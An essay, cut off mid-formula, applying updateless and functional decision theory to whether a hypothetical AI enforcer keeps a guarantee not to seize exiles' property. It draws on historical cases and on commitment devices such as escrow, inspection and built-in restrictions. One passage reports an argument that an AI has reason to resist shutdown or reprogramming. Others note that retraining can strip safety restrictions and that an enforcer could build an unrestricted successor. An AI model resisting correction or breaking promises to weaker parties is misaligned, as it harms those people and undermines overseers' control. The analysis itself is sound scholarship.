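# Updateless and functional decision theory applied to promises made to exiles

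## Promises to exiles and why a ruler may break them

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) evaluate an agent's whole policy, whereas older theories evaluate one act at a time. Both grew out of puzzles in which an agent does badly because others can foresee how it will choose. A ruler's promise to people about to leave is a political puzzle of the same kind.

Exiles here are people who leave a political order with their property, by choice or under pressure. Before they go, the ruler guarantees that nobody will take that property after they leave. The ruler governs through an enforcer, an AI system that carries out the order's rules and could later seize the exiles' property. Once the exiles have gone and are weak, seizing it is profitable. Would an enforcer that chooses by policy still refrain? If so, would that differ from having committed itself beforehand?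 The answers depend on unresolved disputes in decision theory.

### What the guarantee buys

A ruler gives a guarantee because a peaceful departure does the ruler less harm than a fight. People who expect to lose everything on the road have a reason to stay and resist, but a credible promise that they will keep what they own gives them a reason to go.

The surrender of Granada, the last Muslim state in Spain, shows the exchange. Under the treaty of 1491, which appears in English in Milestone Documents' *Surrender Treaty of the Kingdom of Granada*, the city had forty days to hand over the Alhambra and its other fortresses. In return, Ferdinand and Isabella promised that anyone who wished to leave for North Africa could sell their estates to any buyer and travel safely with their gold, silver and merchandise. The Crown broke the treaty within months. One clause gave Granada's unconverted Jews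 three years to leave, but a royal decree of March 1492 ordered all unconverted Jews out of Castile and Aragon by the end of July. The Crown kept the clause against forced conversion for longer, but eventually broke it against Muslims who had stayed. From 1499 Cardinal Cisneros imprisoned those who refused baptism, and the monarchs treated the resulting revolt as grounds for dropping the treaty's protections. Large-scale confiscation came some seventy years later, after another revolt. Muñoz Buendía's *Desamortización-confiscación en el Reino de Granada después del extrañamiento morisco* (1998) describes how the Crown took the property of the moriscos, the Muslims' converted descendants, after expelling them.

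The removal of the Creek Nation from the American Southeast is a closer case, because the promise covered land that the exiles would hold after they left. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounted the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). An act of 1830 let the President assure departing tribes that the United States would "forever secure and guaranty" their new country. In an 1832 treaty the Creek gave up all their land east of the Mississippi, and a second treaty in 1833 fixed the borders of a "permanent home" in the West, with legal title to follow. Congress later wanted to open up that land, but in 1894 its negotiators reported that the Creek would not cede any of it. Congress abolished the Creek courts in 1898, obtained an agreement in 1901 that split the common land into individual parcels, and loosened the limits on selling them in 1908. Many parcels passed to outsiders.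 In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court had held that Congress has the authority to breach its own treaties. The 2020 decision did hold the government to its word on one point, ruling that the reservation still exists in law, but only because Congress had never clearly ended it.

The Creek case is limited evidence about promise-breaking. Gorsuch called the move west "ostensibly voluntary", so the government depended less on the Creek believing it than a ruler with no other option would. Also, the Congress that broke the promise was not the one that made it. An AI enforcer could be the same agent at both dates, which makes the question of whether it would keep its own promise clearer than it usually is in historical cases.

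### An enforcer with nothing above it

Congress could break its promise because no court could stop it. The enforcer is a hypothetical system in a similar position, with fewer checks. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to take on a growing range of roles in the legal system, with limited or no human oversight. Suppose one of those roles is to register, freeze and transfer property under a state's rules. A court that ruled against such a system would have to rely on it to carry out the judgment.

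A rival power might be able to make a ruler keep a promise when a court cannot, but there may be no rival. Andy Hall, writing for the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), describes one form of AI dictatorship as a company "too powerful to regulate, compete with, or resist"; in another, a state controls the dominant model. Ordinary political theory offers limited help with such a ruler. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of governance have always presumed that governors and governed have comparable cognitive ability, and that much of the theory rests on this presumption. Hall's essay *The Enlightened Absolutists* concludes from the history of the English Crown that constraints on a ruler must be self-enforcing. So if nobody outside can compel the enforcer, the guarantee holds only when the enforcer itself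 would choose to keep it.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models what happens without a court. A superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and the humans can then punish a theft or let it pass. Thompson solves the game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then what each earlier player would do, knowing what follows. If punishing the theft would harm the humans less than the theft itself, they will punish it, and the AI, foreseeing this, buys the zinc. If punishing would harm them more, they will let the theft pass, so the AI's best move is to steal.

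Thompson argues that catastrophe requires a lack of sanctions, people with no way out, and an AI that cares little about the future. The case of the exiles stipulates the lack of sanctions and leaves future dealings aside. If a court or a foreign army would punish seizure, the enforcer would keep its promise out of fear, and no theory of policies would be needed to explain why.

### The exile game

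A small game with fixed numbers makes the problem precise. The enforcer gives the guarantee. The exiles then predict whether the enforcer will keep it, and they leave only if they predict that it will. If they leave, the enforcer chooses between keeping the guarantee and seizing the property. If they stay, they resist and the game ends.

| Outcome | Worth to the enforcer |
|---|---|
| The exiles refuse to leave | 0 |
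| The exiles leave and the enforcer keeps the guarantee | 100 |
| The exiles leave and the enforcer seizes their property | 120 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much the enforcer values each outcome, whatever it cares about. The extra 20 from seizure is a net figure, with any losses from carrying it out already subtracted. The exiles would most like to leave with their property, but would rather stay and fight than leave and lose it. They predict the enforcer's choice correctly with probability *p*, whichever choice it makes. They are always right at *p* = 1 and do no better than chance at *p* = 0.5.

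When *p* = 1, we can solve the game by working backward. At the last move the exiles have gone, and the enforcer seizes because that gives it 120, while keeping the guarantee gives it 100. The exiles can predict this, so they refuse to leave, and the enforcer ends up with 0. Both sides would have preferred a kept guarantee, worth 100 to the enforcer, to a fight. A more solemn guarantee does not help, since an enforcer that meant to seize would use the same words.

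When the exiles sometimes err, the enforcer's options can be compared by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the exiles judge the enforcer correctly with probability *p* = 0.9. An enforcer that is going to seize gets them to leave only when they misjudge it, so its expected utility at the outset is 0.1 × 120 = 12. An enforcer that is going to keep the guarantee persuades them to leave when they judge it correctly, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 = 90. At the outset it is therefore much better to be an enforcer that will keep its word, even though seizing is better by 20 at the last move.

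Philosophers know this structure from Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in a desert asks for a lift from a driver who is very good at reading faces. The traveller can pay only after reaching town. In the version in LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, both are perfectly selfish, so the traveller will have no motive to pay once in town. The driver can tell, and leaves the traveller in the desert. The enforcer corresponds to the traveller and the exiles to the driver.

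### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but best abandoned when the time comes to carry it out. In the standard analysis, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott asked why governments that do the best they can at every moment still get poor results. They called a plan consistent if each step is the best choice at its own date, taking all earlier decisions as given and assuming that the government will choose later steps in the same way. They showed that a consistent plan is generally not the best plan.

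Two periods are enough for the proof. The government takes a measure π₁ in the first period and π₂ in the second. The public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S is the social objective that the government wants to maximise. What the public does in the first period depends partly on what it expects in the second, so x₁ is a function X₁ of both π₁ and π₂, while x₂ is a function X₂ of x₁ and both measures. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as settled. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would include one further term in its calculation:

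∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

The first factor is the effect of the later measure on the earlier decision. The bracket is the effect of that decision on the social objective, both directly and through x₂. Kydland and Prescott point out that the consistent plan is optimal only if one of the two is zero. The exile game has discrete choices, but the same two quantities appear in it. Neither is zero, because a switch from seizing to keeping changes what well-informed exiles do, and their departure is worth 100.

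In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, inventors are in roughly the same position as the exiles. Once someone has developed a new product, it is efficient to refuse a patent and let everybody copy it. But a government that always reasoned this way would remove much of the incentive to invent. Hardly anyone thinks patent policy should work like that, and Kydland and Prescott use the example to suggest that the same reasoning is no better for inflation policy.

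In *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), a paper written for their Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that the problem arises even when the government wants only what is best for its citizens. It also arises when the policymaker weighs every future consequence of each decision, as Kydland and Prescott's does, because by the time of the second choice people have already formed the expectations it might have shaped. An enforcer that profits at the exiles' expense is therefore an easier case for the theory than the one Kydland and Prescott had in mind. Their remedy was rules that are hard to change. Such rules are a form of precommitment, an earlier act that removes the later option of breaking a promise or makes that option less attractive.

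### What the enforcer knows when it chooses

Decision theorists describe the same reversal in terms of belief. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes its observations into account, and updating is revising those probabilities in light of what it observes. With *p* at 0.9, an enforcer that is going to seize starts with a 0.1 chance that the exiles will leave, so its expected payoff is 12 rather than 120, compared with 90 for keeping the promise. Once the enforcer sees the exiles leave, that chance is 1 whether it is going to keep the promise or seize, and seizing now pays 120 compared with 100 for keeping. Updating has changed the probabilities but not the enforcer's aims or the payoffs.

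Under the two most common decision theories, an agent updates on what it has observed before it chooses. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it then chooses the act with the best causal effects. Seizing the property cannot cause the exiles to have stayed at home, so only the extra 20 counts, and the enforcer should seize. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. An enforcer that has watched the exiles leave learns nothing more about whether they left from its own choice, so it should seize under EDT as well.

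In UDT and FDT, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might observe. "If they leave, keep the guarantee; if they refuse, fight" is one policy for the enforcer, and "if they leave, seize; if they refuse, fight" is another. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Wei Dai first set out UDT, says that CDT and EDT select the best action according to the agent's present beliefs, while UDT selects the best policy according to the agent's prior.

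Standard game theory gives the same answer as CDT here, and the LessWrong entry illustrates this with a threat. Alice announces that she will beat Bob up if he steals from her. Bob would not steal from someone who was sure to retaliate. Yet once he has stolen something small, retaliating only leaves Alice worse off, so game theorists rule out the solution in which she is the sort of person who follows through, even though Bob never steals in that solution. They apply a condition called subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onward, including points that the plan itself would prevent the players from reaching. Keeping the guarantee fails this condition because, once the exiles have left, the ruler gets 120 by breaking it and only 100 by keeping it.

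## The view that a rational enforcer seizes unless something stops it

Many decision theorists accept what CDT and EDT imply about the exile game. On their view, an enforcer that keeps the guarantee after the exiles have gone chooses badly, even if it profits from being the kind of enforcer that keeps guarantees. They conclude that a ruler who wants people to believe a guarantee has to change the payoffs, or remove the option of seizing, before the exiles decide.

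### The case for seizing

By the time the enforcer chooses, the exiles have crossed the border and the ruler has already benefited from their peaceful departure. Seizing the property cannot undo that benefit. If the exiles expected the enforcer to keep its word, seizing proves them wrong, but it yields 20 more than keeping the guarantee whatever they predicted.

The payoffs already include everything the enforcer cares about, so the cruelty of seizure, or the risk of frightening the next group whom the ruler wants to leave, is not an additional reason against it. An enforcer that pitied the exiles, or still had other people to persuade, might not gain 20 by seizing, and would then be in a different game. Anyone who accepts the payoffs and still recommends keeping the guarantee is asking the enforcer to knowingly accept less of what it values.

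The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Posts on: Decision Theory*, calls the principle behind such arguments "Could-Have-Done-Better": an agent should not choose an act if it knows that some alternative it can identify would leave it better off. Philosophers usually discuss the principle through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the player would take only that box. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more. Schwarz adds a second argument, in which a friend of the player has looked inside the opaque box and would advise taking both, whatever she saw. The enforcer already has this kind of knowledge, because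 it has watched the exiles leave.

CDT and EDT reach the verdict for different reasons, and a small change to the game makes them disagree. Suppose the enforcer must send sealed orders to its agents abroad before it learns whether the exiles have left, and let *q* be the probability it assigns to their having left. CDT treats *q* as unaffected by the orders, so seizing is worth 120*q* and keeping is worth 100*q*, which makes seizing better unless *q* is zero. EDT treats the orders as evidence of what the exiles predicted, so the figures from the outset apply: if the exiles are right nine times in ten, an order to keep the guarantee is worth 90 and an order to seize is worth 12. An enforcer that follows EDT therefore keeps the guarantee as long as it doesn't know whether the exiles have left.

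An evidential enforcer changes its decision when it sees the empty houses, because the comparison is then 120 against 100. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who set out FDT in *Functional Decision Theory*, count this against EDT. They point out that an evidential agent in such a case would pay for a blindfold, although economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off. In the exile game, a blindfold that the exiles could foresee would be worth as much as 78 to the enforcer, the difference between 90 and 12.

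### Rewarded irrationality

An enforcer that would seize usually ends up with nothing, because the exiles see what it would do and stay. Critics of CDT have long made the same point about Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box tend to leave with a million and those who take both with a thousand. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic answer for those who take both in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, he held that someone who predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich, and that this is not evidence about what is rational.

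Lewis did not think he could force this conclusion on his opponents. Under EDT, if a player expects the predictor to have richly rewarded one choice and not the other, the rewarded choice is rational. Lewis imagined a predictor who switched to rewarding whichever choice is irrational under EDT, and showed that the story contradicts itself. Followers of EDT can therefore deny that being rational ever loses them the million, and Lewis called the result a standoff. But he was considering a player who has not seen what the predictor did. In the exile game, EDT also recommends seizing, so an evidential enforcer ends up as poor as a causal one, and EDT's defenders need Lewis's reply themselves.

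James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, made a similar reply in 1999. As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise it, we should not think less of an agent for landing in a situation that punishes rational predispositions. They answer that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether taking both boxes is rational. They also distinguish Newcomb's predictor from someone who rewards only people who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. That person rewards a way of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she foresees. The exiles are like Newcomb's predictor, because they would leave if they expected the enforcer to keep the guarantee, whatever decision theory led it to do so.

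That answer shows that the exiles are not being arbitrary, but it does not settle how to compare the enforcers. Suppose a hundred enforcers would seize and a hundred would keep their word, and the exiles predict which kind they face correctly nine times in ten. Ten of the seizers have exiles who leave, and these seizers collect 120 each, or 1,200 in all. Ninety of the keepers have exiles who leave, and these keepers collect 100 each, or 9,000 in all. Schwarz argues that such totals matter only if the agents all face the same choice. If a host offers a five-star menu to people who have endorsed CDT and a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread to people who have endorsed EDT, the better dinners are no evidence for CDT. Among enforcers whose exiles have already left, every seizer collects more than every keeper.

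Both sides agree on the arithmetic. In *Riches and Rationality*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Chloe, who takes both boxes, tells Erica, who took one, that Erica would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose correctly. A ruler deciding which enforcer to build has good reason to compare the totals of 1,200 and 9,000, but once the exiles have left, the enforcer can choose only between 120 and 100.

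Defenders of seizing can accept both comparisons because they separate the rationality of an act from the value of being disposed to perform it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls it standard lore that being irrational is sometimes better for you. A man blackmailed over a secret would rather pay than see himself and the blackmailer ruined. If he were irrational enough to refuse, and the blackmailer knew it, she would leave him alone. He therefore has good reason to want that disposition, even though he would have no reason to act on it once the demand arrived. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong essay, describes the opposite assumption as common on that forum, that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have.

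Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent that can bind itself in advance should do so, and will then take one box. But it won't decide to take one box, because binding has turned its later self into something like an automaton that carries out a plan. In his view nobody can rationally decide to take one box, though a rational agent may end up taking one. Similarly, an enforcer that keeps its guarantee because someone has locked the vault hasn't decided to keep it.

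The drawback of this view is that a rational agent will want to restrict what its later self can do, even though that later self is just as rational and has the same aims. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce in a 2015 conversation, accept this drawback and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time. Anyone who agrees with these theorists will look for whatever can make seizing unprofitable or impossible.

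### Incentives that might protect the exiles

The simplest remedy is an arrangement under which the enforcer is no better off for seizing. Thompson considers four such arrangements for his zinc-seeking AI, each with a weaker human population than the last. The first is the threat of punishment, which works only if the humans would rather punish a theft than let it pass. The exiles are too weak to punish anyone, so they would need a protector, which by the same rule would act only if it treated their loss as its own.

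Thompson then removes the punishment and adds rival AIs, each able to steal only within its own territory. The game now repeats without end. The AI can steal everything or skim off part, and if it ever steals everything, people move some of their production to a rival for good. Let *S* be what the AI gains from stealing everything once, *T* what it gains from skimming in each period, and *s* what it can still take in each period after people have fled. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. It skims if

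δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is the discounted loss of later takings, and the right side is the immediate gain from taking everything. With *S* at 100, *T* at 60 and *s* at 20, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5.

People who have already left can no longer threaten to flee. If they have settled in a rival's territory, the rival's strength may protect them from their old ruler, but the rival can then skim from them. If the old ruler can still reach them, they have nowhere further to run. In Thompson's model, the AI never goes back to buying once punishment is gone, because even reduced theft is more profitable than buying at the market price, so threatening to flee can at most reduce people's losses. Regular skimming would breach a guarantee to exiles that nobody will take their property.

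In the third arrangement, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. People who lose everything have little reason to produce, so theft again reduces what the AI can take later, and whether it steals or taxes depends on the same inequality. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a secure autocrat may treat subjects better than a roving bandit does. Thompson expects an AI to prefer taxing because it has backups and no natural lifespan, and so can be expected to be patient.

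This gives the exiles no protection, however patient the enforcer is, because they no longer produce anything for it. If it leaves them alone, it takes nothing from them now or later, so *T* is zero. After robbing them, it has nothing more to take, so *s* is also zero. The condition becomes δ*S* ≥ *S*, which no discount factor below 1 can satisfy. The enforcer's other subjects could still protect the exiles by producing less after a seizure abroad. But if the enforcer robs only people who leave, those who remain may conclude that staying is safe. A ruler who lives off its subjects' output might even welcome a seizure that discouraged others from leaving.

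Thompson's last arrangement is a single encounter with an AI that has no long-term stake in anyone. The humans move first, and if they produce a surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is little worth stealing, and the AI must either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to make. It pays if β ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is the value of buying, *I* is the value of ignoring them, and β is its discount factor for the wait until delivery. Thompson takes the logic from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The arrangement works because the goods do not exist yet and so cannot be stolen, whereas the exiles already have property, which is why they wanted a guarantee. They could leave with skills instead of goods and sell their future work for payment in advance, but they would then give up the property the guarantee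 was meant to protect.

So once the exiles have left, each of the four protects them only if someone else acts for them, whether a protector, a rival ruler or the subjects who stayed. Exiles who still have something to sell to the old order would be an exception. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) builds a larger argument on trade of that kind.

Salib and Goldstein discuss conflict between humans and AI systems that are at least as capable as humans. They argue that present law puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. An AI company wants to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue for harm. A contract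 in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But a court could enforce small exchanges that benefit both sides, such as a human trading computing power for a medical discovery. Over many such exchanges, continued peace becomes worth more than anything either side could win by attacking.

In the exile game, even a small amount of future trade would be enough to deter seizure. Suppose the enforcer gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, and a seizure would end trade worth *g* to it every year from next year on. By seizing, it would lose trade worth 9*g*, which outweighs the gain of 20 if *g* is above about 2.2. Salib and Goldstein think that weaker parties can keep something to sell for a long time. Even if AI systems became better than humans at every task, humans might retain a comparative advantage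 in some of them, so that an AI would do better to buy some things from humans and spend its own effort elsewhere.

The guarantee, however, resembles the kind of promise that Salib and Goldstein think will fail. It is a single large promise not to do something, and they doubt that bare rights, such as an AI's right not to be shut down arbitrarily, can keep the peace. Such rights are roughly zero-sum, and the side that grants them cannot credibly promise to honour them as the balance of power shifts. A staged departure, with each group leaving only after the previous one has settled safely, would look more like repeated trade. But everyone can foresee that once the last group has left, the enforcer will have no later departure to protect and can seize from all of them. By backward induction, the first group should not leave either.

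### Binding the enforcer beforehand

If incentives will not protect the exiles, the ruler can try to give up the power to seize. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own discretion to encourage investment, and that a misaligned AI might do the same by fixing a tax schedule or capping its share. But an enforcer with no stake in the exiles' future output would need a different reason to limit itself, namely that it wants the exiles to leave.

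The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to free his captive but fears that the captive will talk. The captive can solve the problem by confessing to something shameful, or by doing something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he informs. The social theorist Jon Elster took Ulysses as his model of self-binding. Before the ship reaches the Sirens, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his pleas. This works because the crew follow those orders, but an enforcer with nobody above it has no one to restrain it in this way.

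In the exile game, any such device must reduce the value of seizing by more than 20, or the enforcer will still seize. If the exiles are right nine times in ten, the device, like the blindfold, is worth at most 78 to the ruler at the outset. The ruler could therefore give up well over 20 for it and still gain, if the exiles can believe in it.

Money spent in advance does not make the promise more credible. A ruler who spends 50 on gifts and ceremonies before the exiles leave will still get 70 for seizing and only 50 for keeping the guarantee. A ruler who means to seize also gains more from the departure, and so has more reason to pay for the ceremony. Patell and Guest (2026) make this argument about states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they consider how the United States, if it alone had very powerful AI, could convince its adversaries that it would not use the AI to destroy them. Sacrifices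 that a state makes regardless of what it does later cannot reassure anyone, because an aggressive state would make them too and wait to act. Only a penalty for breaking the promise, or a barrier to breaking it, could help.

| Device | What it costs | Who must observe it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise backed by reputation | Little, unless the ruler breaks it | The exiles, and audiences able to punish a breach | A ruler who no longer needs those audiences |
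| Constitutional limit | Freedom of action, including in emergencies | The exiles, and the body that checks the ruler | That body, or a ruler strong enough to ignore it |
| Bond held by a third party | Full control of assets worth more than the gain from seizing | The exiles and the holder | The ruler, by force; a dishonest holder |
| Hostages | The hostages' liberty and perhaps their lives | Both sides | Rescuers, or captors who harm the hostages anyway |
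| Rule built into the enforcer | Flexibility, and the ability to correct mistakes | Inspectors whom the exiles trust | Anyone who can retrain or replace the enforcer |
| Physical limit on where it can act | Development time and lost defensive uses | Inspectors of the hardware and of any substitutes | Anyone who can tamper with it or build an unrestricted system |
| Automatic penalty for seizure | The risk of a false alarm | Both sides, who must agree on what triggers it | Anyone who can deceive the trigger or build around it |

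Reputation is the easiest commitment device to set up, but the weakest here. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries when the breach benefits the country, and an overwhelmingly strong state might not care what other states think. The ruler's remaining subjects may likewise profit from what it takes from the exiles. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment between AI agents, adds that reputation works only when monitoring is accurate and players are patient. Ordinary contracts leave some cases unspecified and cost money to enforce.

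A constitution constrains a ruler more if the ruler depends on the body that guards it. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England's Crown could borrow more easily after 1688 because Parliament had gained enough control over its finances to make its promises to lenders believable. The Crown would need to borrow again, and many lenders had friends in Parliament. Exiles have neither advantage. The Creek had treaties with the United States, but the legislature that should have upheld them broke them. When an AI enforces all of an order's rules, a constitutional limit on the AI also depends on the AI applying it to itself.

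In an escrow arrangement, an independent party holds the ruler's assets and returns them only if the ruler keeps its word. Such a bond does not depend on anyone's goodwill towards the exiles. Patell and Guest point out that the ruler can wait until the assets are returned and seize the next day. Their best answer is an asset the ruler can keep using while someone else holds it. For example, a state could house many of its AI chips in a foreign country and run them remotely, and the host could confiscate or destroy them after a breach. The country that took in the exiles would be a natural host.

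The size of the bond is harder to settle. Assets worth more than 20 when the exiles leave might be worth very little to a ruler whom AI has since made far richer. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest using things that growth would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A ruler strong enough to rob the exiles may also be strong enough to rob the holder, but the holder could destroy the assets at the first sign of a seizure, which would force the ruler to attack both at once. Hostages work the same way and have the same problems, and the people held have usually done nothing wrong. For an AI enforcer, the hostage would have to be something the AI itself values, and computing capacity is an obvious candidate.

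### An enforcer that cannot seize

Building the enforcer so that it never seizes exiles' property would remove the temptation. The economists Ao and Wu (2026) model such a device in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. People play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents, and each can choose an agent that can only cooperate or one that can also defect. Someone who visibly chooses the restricted agent does not have to prove good intentions, because the agent cannot act on bad ones. This can allow people to cooperate when they would otherwise distrust each other too much to try.

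The benefit depends on the other side seeing the restriction, and Ao and Wu find that it weakens when people only sometimes observe which agent they face. Existing disclosure standards provide only some of the needed information. The Agent2Agent protocol, for instance, has an agent publish a card stating its identity, provider and capabilities, but the card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do. Patell and Guest's account of what adversaries would have to verify implies that exiles would need to know both that this enforcer will not seize and that the ruler has no other capable system hidden. Establishing the second fact could require intrusive tracking of computing hardware across the country.

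Even a sound inspection can go out of date. *Conditional Recall* discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which players commit to programs that read each other's code, and notes that it has a problem if someone can change the code after inspection. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo common forms of safety training. The enforcer might also help build a successor without the restriction. Designers could require each generation to pass the rule on to the next, but they would be deliberately making the system hard to correct, and the same technique could lock in a bad rule as firmly as a good one.

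The ruler may not want a perfect restriction. Ao and Wu find that a restriction that occasionally fails can be more attractive to its user than one that never does, as long as failures are rare enough that others keep cooperating. The same is true in the exile game. If the exiles will accept a one-in-twenty chance of seizure, a ruler whose enforcer seizes that often can expect 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 120 = 101, slightly more than the 100 it would get from an enforcer that never seizes. Inspectors should therefore expect the ruler to leave a small gap on purpose.

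A restriction that works can expose the ruler to exploitation. In Ao and Wu's main model, selfish people take advantage of those whose agents can only cooperate, and cooperative types become rarer until nobody uses the restricted agent. Exiles who knew that the enforcer could never touch their property might use it to pay for an attack on the ruler. An exception for hostile exiles would address this, but it would also give the enforcer a pretext for seizure, much as Ferdinand and Isabella used a revolt to justify dropping the protections they had promised at Granada. Ao and Wu find that the danger can disappear when people are free to refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unrestricted agent, although this is only one of several possible outcomes. Exiles have that freedom only until they leave.

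Physical limits avoid some of the trouble with training. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They observe that such a weapon has to judge whether an attack has happened, and that both its owner and its enemies have reason to falsify the evidence. With a geographical limit, the machine needs to establish only where it is. An enforcer whose powers stopped at the border could not confiscate goods on the other side, though it could still freeze whatever the exiles had left in banks at home. Another option is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to the ruler's data centres when sensors detect a breach. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a rough precedent, since United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Enemies would have a reason to fake a breach, and the harsher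 the penalty, the more certain the ruler will want to be that they can't.

All of these devices face two problems that Patell and Guest describe for states. The ruler chooses the device while it is comparatively weak but faces the temptation when it is much stronger, so a loss that was large at the start may later be trivial. Its aims may also change in the meantime, and for an AI enforcer, a single round of retraining could change them. Patell and Guest are more hopeful where the weaker side is unsure how much power the stronger side will gain and whether it wants to use it. Several imperfect devices together might then be enough, since the exiles need only enough confidence to make leaving better than fighting.

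Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants, by building one that follows CDT but cares about other people. If an enforcer cared more about keeping its word than about the 20 it stood to gain, it would keep the guarantee under CDT even with no lock on the vault. Like the other remedies, this one has to be in place before the exiles decide. Yudkowsky and Soares object that arranging a precommitment for each new problem takes foresight and can use up resources. If the exiles must decide overnight, before anyone can post a bond or inspect a machine, they can rely only on the enforcer's own choice.

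## How policy selection handles Parfit's hitchhiker

The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position as an enforcer that nobody has had time to bind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000, payable at a cash machine in the city, and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

CDT and EDT both recommend that a traveller who has reached the city keep his money, for the same reasons they recommend that the enforcer seize. He can work this out in the desert, so he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves without him.

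Suppose the driver predicts correctly 99 times in 100, whether or not the traveller would pay. A traveller who would pay gets a lift 99 times in 100 and dies the other time, so his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A traveller who would refuse dies 99 times in 100 and otherwise rides free, so his expected loss is $990,000. Payers do better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, because the fare is so small compared with the value of a life.

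Many people feel that a rational traveller pays. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the transparent Newcomb problem, which they take from Gary Drescher (2006). The player can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the player, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Most people think a player who sees two full boxes should take both, and CDT and EDT recommend the same. Yet the problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker, since in each a benefit worth a million goes to those who would give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that intuitions differ because of the framing, as one story involves money on a table and the other a person dying in a desert. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to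 framing deserve little trust, though that should also lower our trust in the intuition that the traveller ought to pay.

### Subjunctive dependence

A theory that recommends paying has to connect the traveller's choice in the city with the driver's earlier judgement. FDT does this through subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, because both compute the same function. The inference isn't certain, since a cosmic ray could make one of them malfunction. A driver who accurately predicts how the traveller reasons is like the second calculator. Her forecast and his choice both depend on what his decision procedure outputs when he has reached the city.

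Someone who follows FDT assumes that if their decision procedure gave a different answer, an accurate forecast of that answer would be different too. This does not require signals that travel back in time. Correlation alone is not enough to establish such a link. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

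This gives FDT a reply to the argument that seizing the exiles' property yields 20 more whatever the exiles predicted. That argument changes the enforcer's act but holds the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They argue that every decision theory has its own way of imagining alternatives, and so its own idea of when one act is better than another whatever else is true. If so, the argument for seizing restates CDT without independently supporting it. A defender of seizing can answer that the enforcer can see that the exiles have gone and isn't guessing at a sum.

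### What CDT and FDT compute

The two theories use similar formulas. After observing *x*, an agent chooses the act *a* that maximises:

CDT: E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

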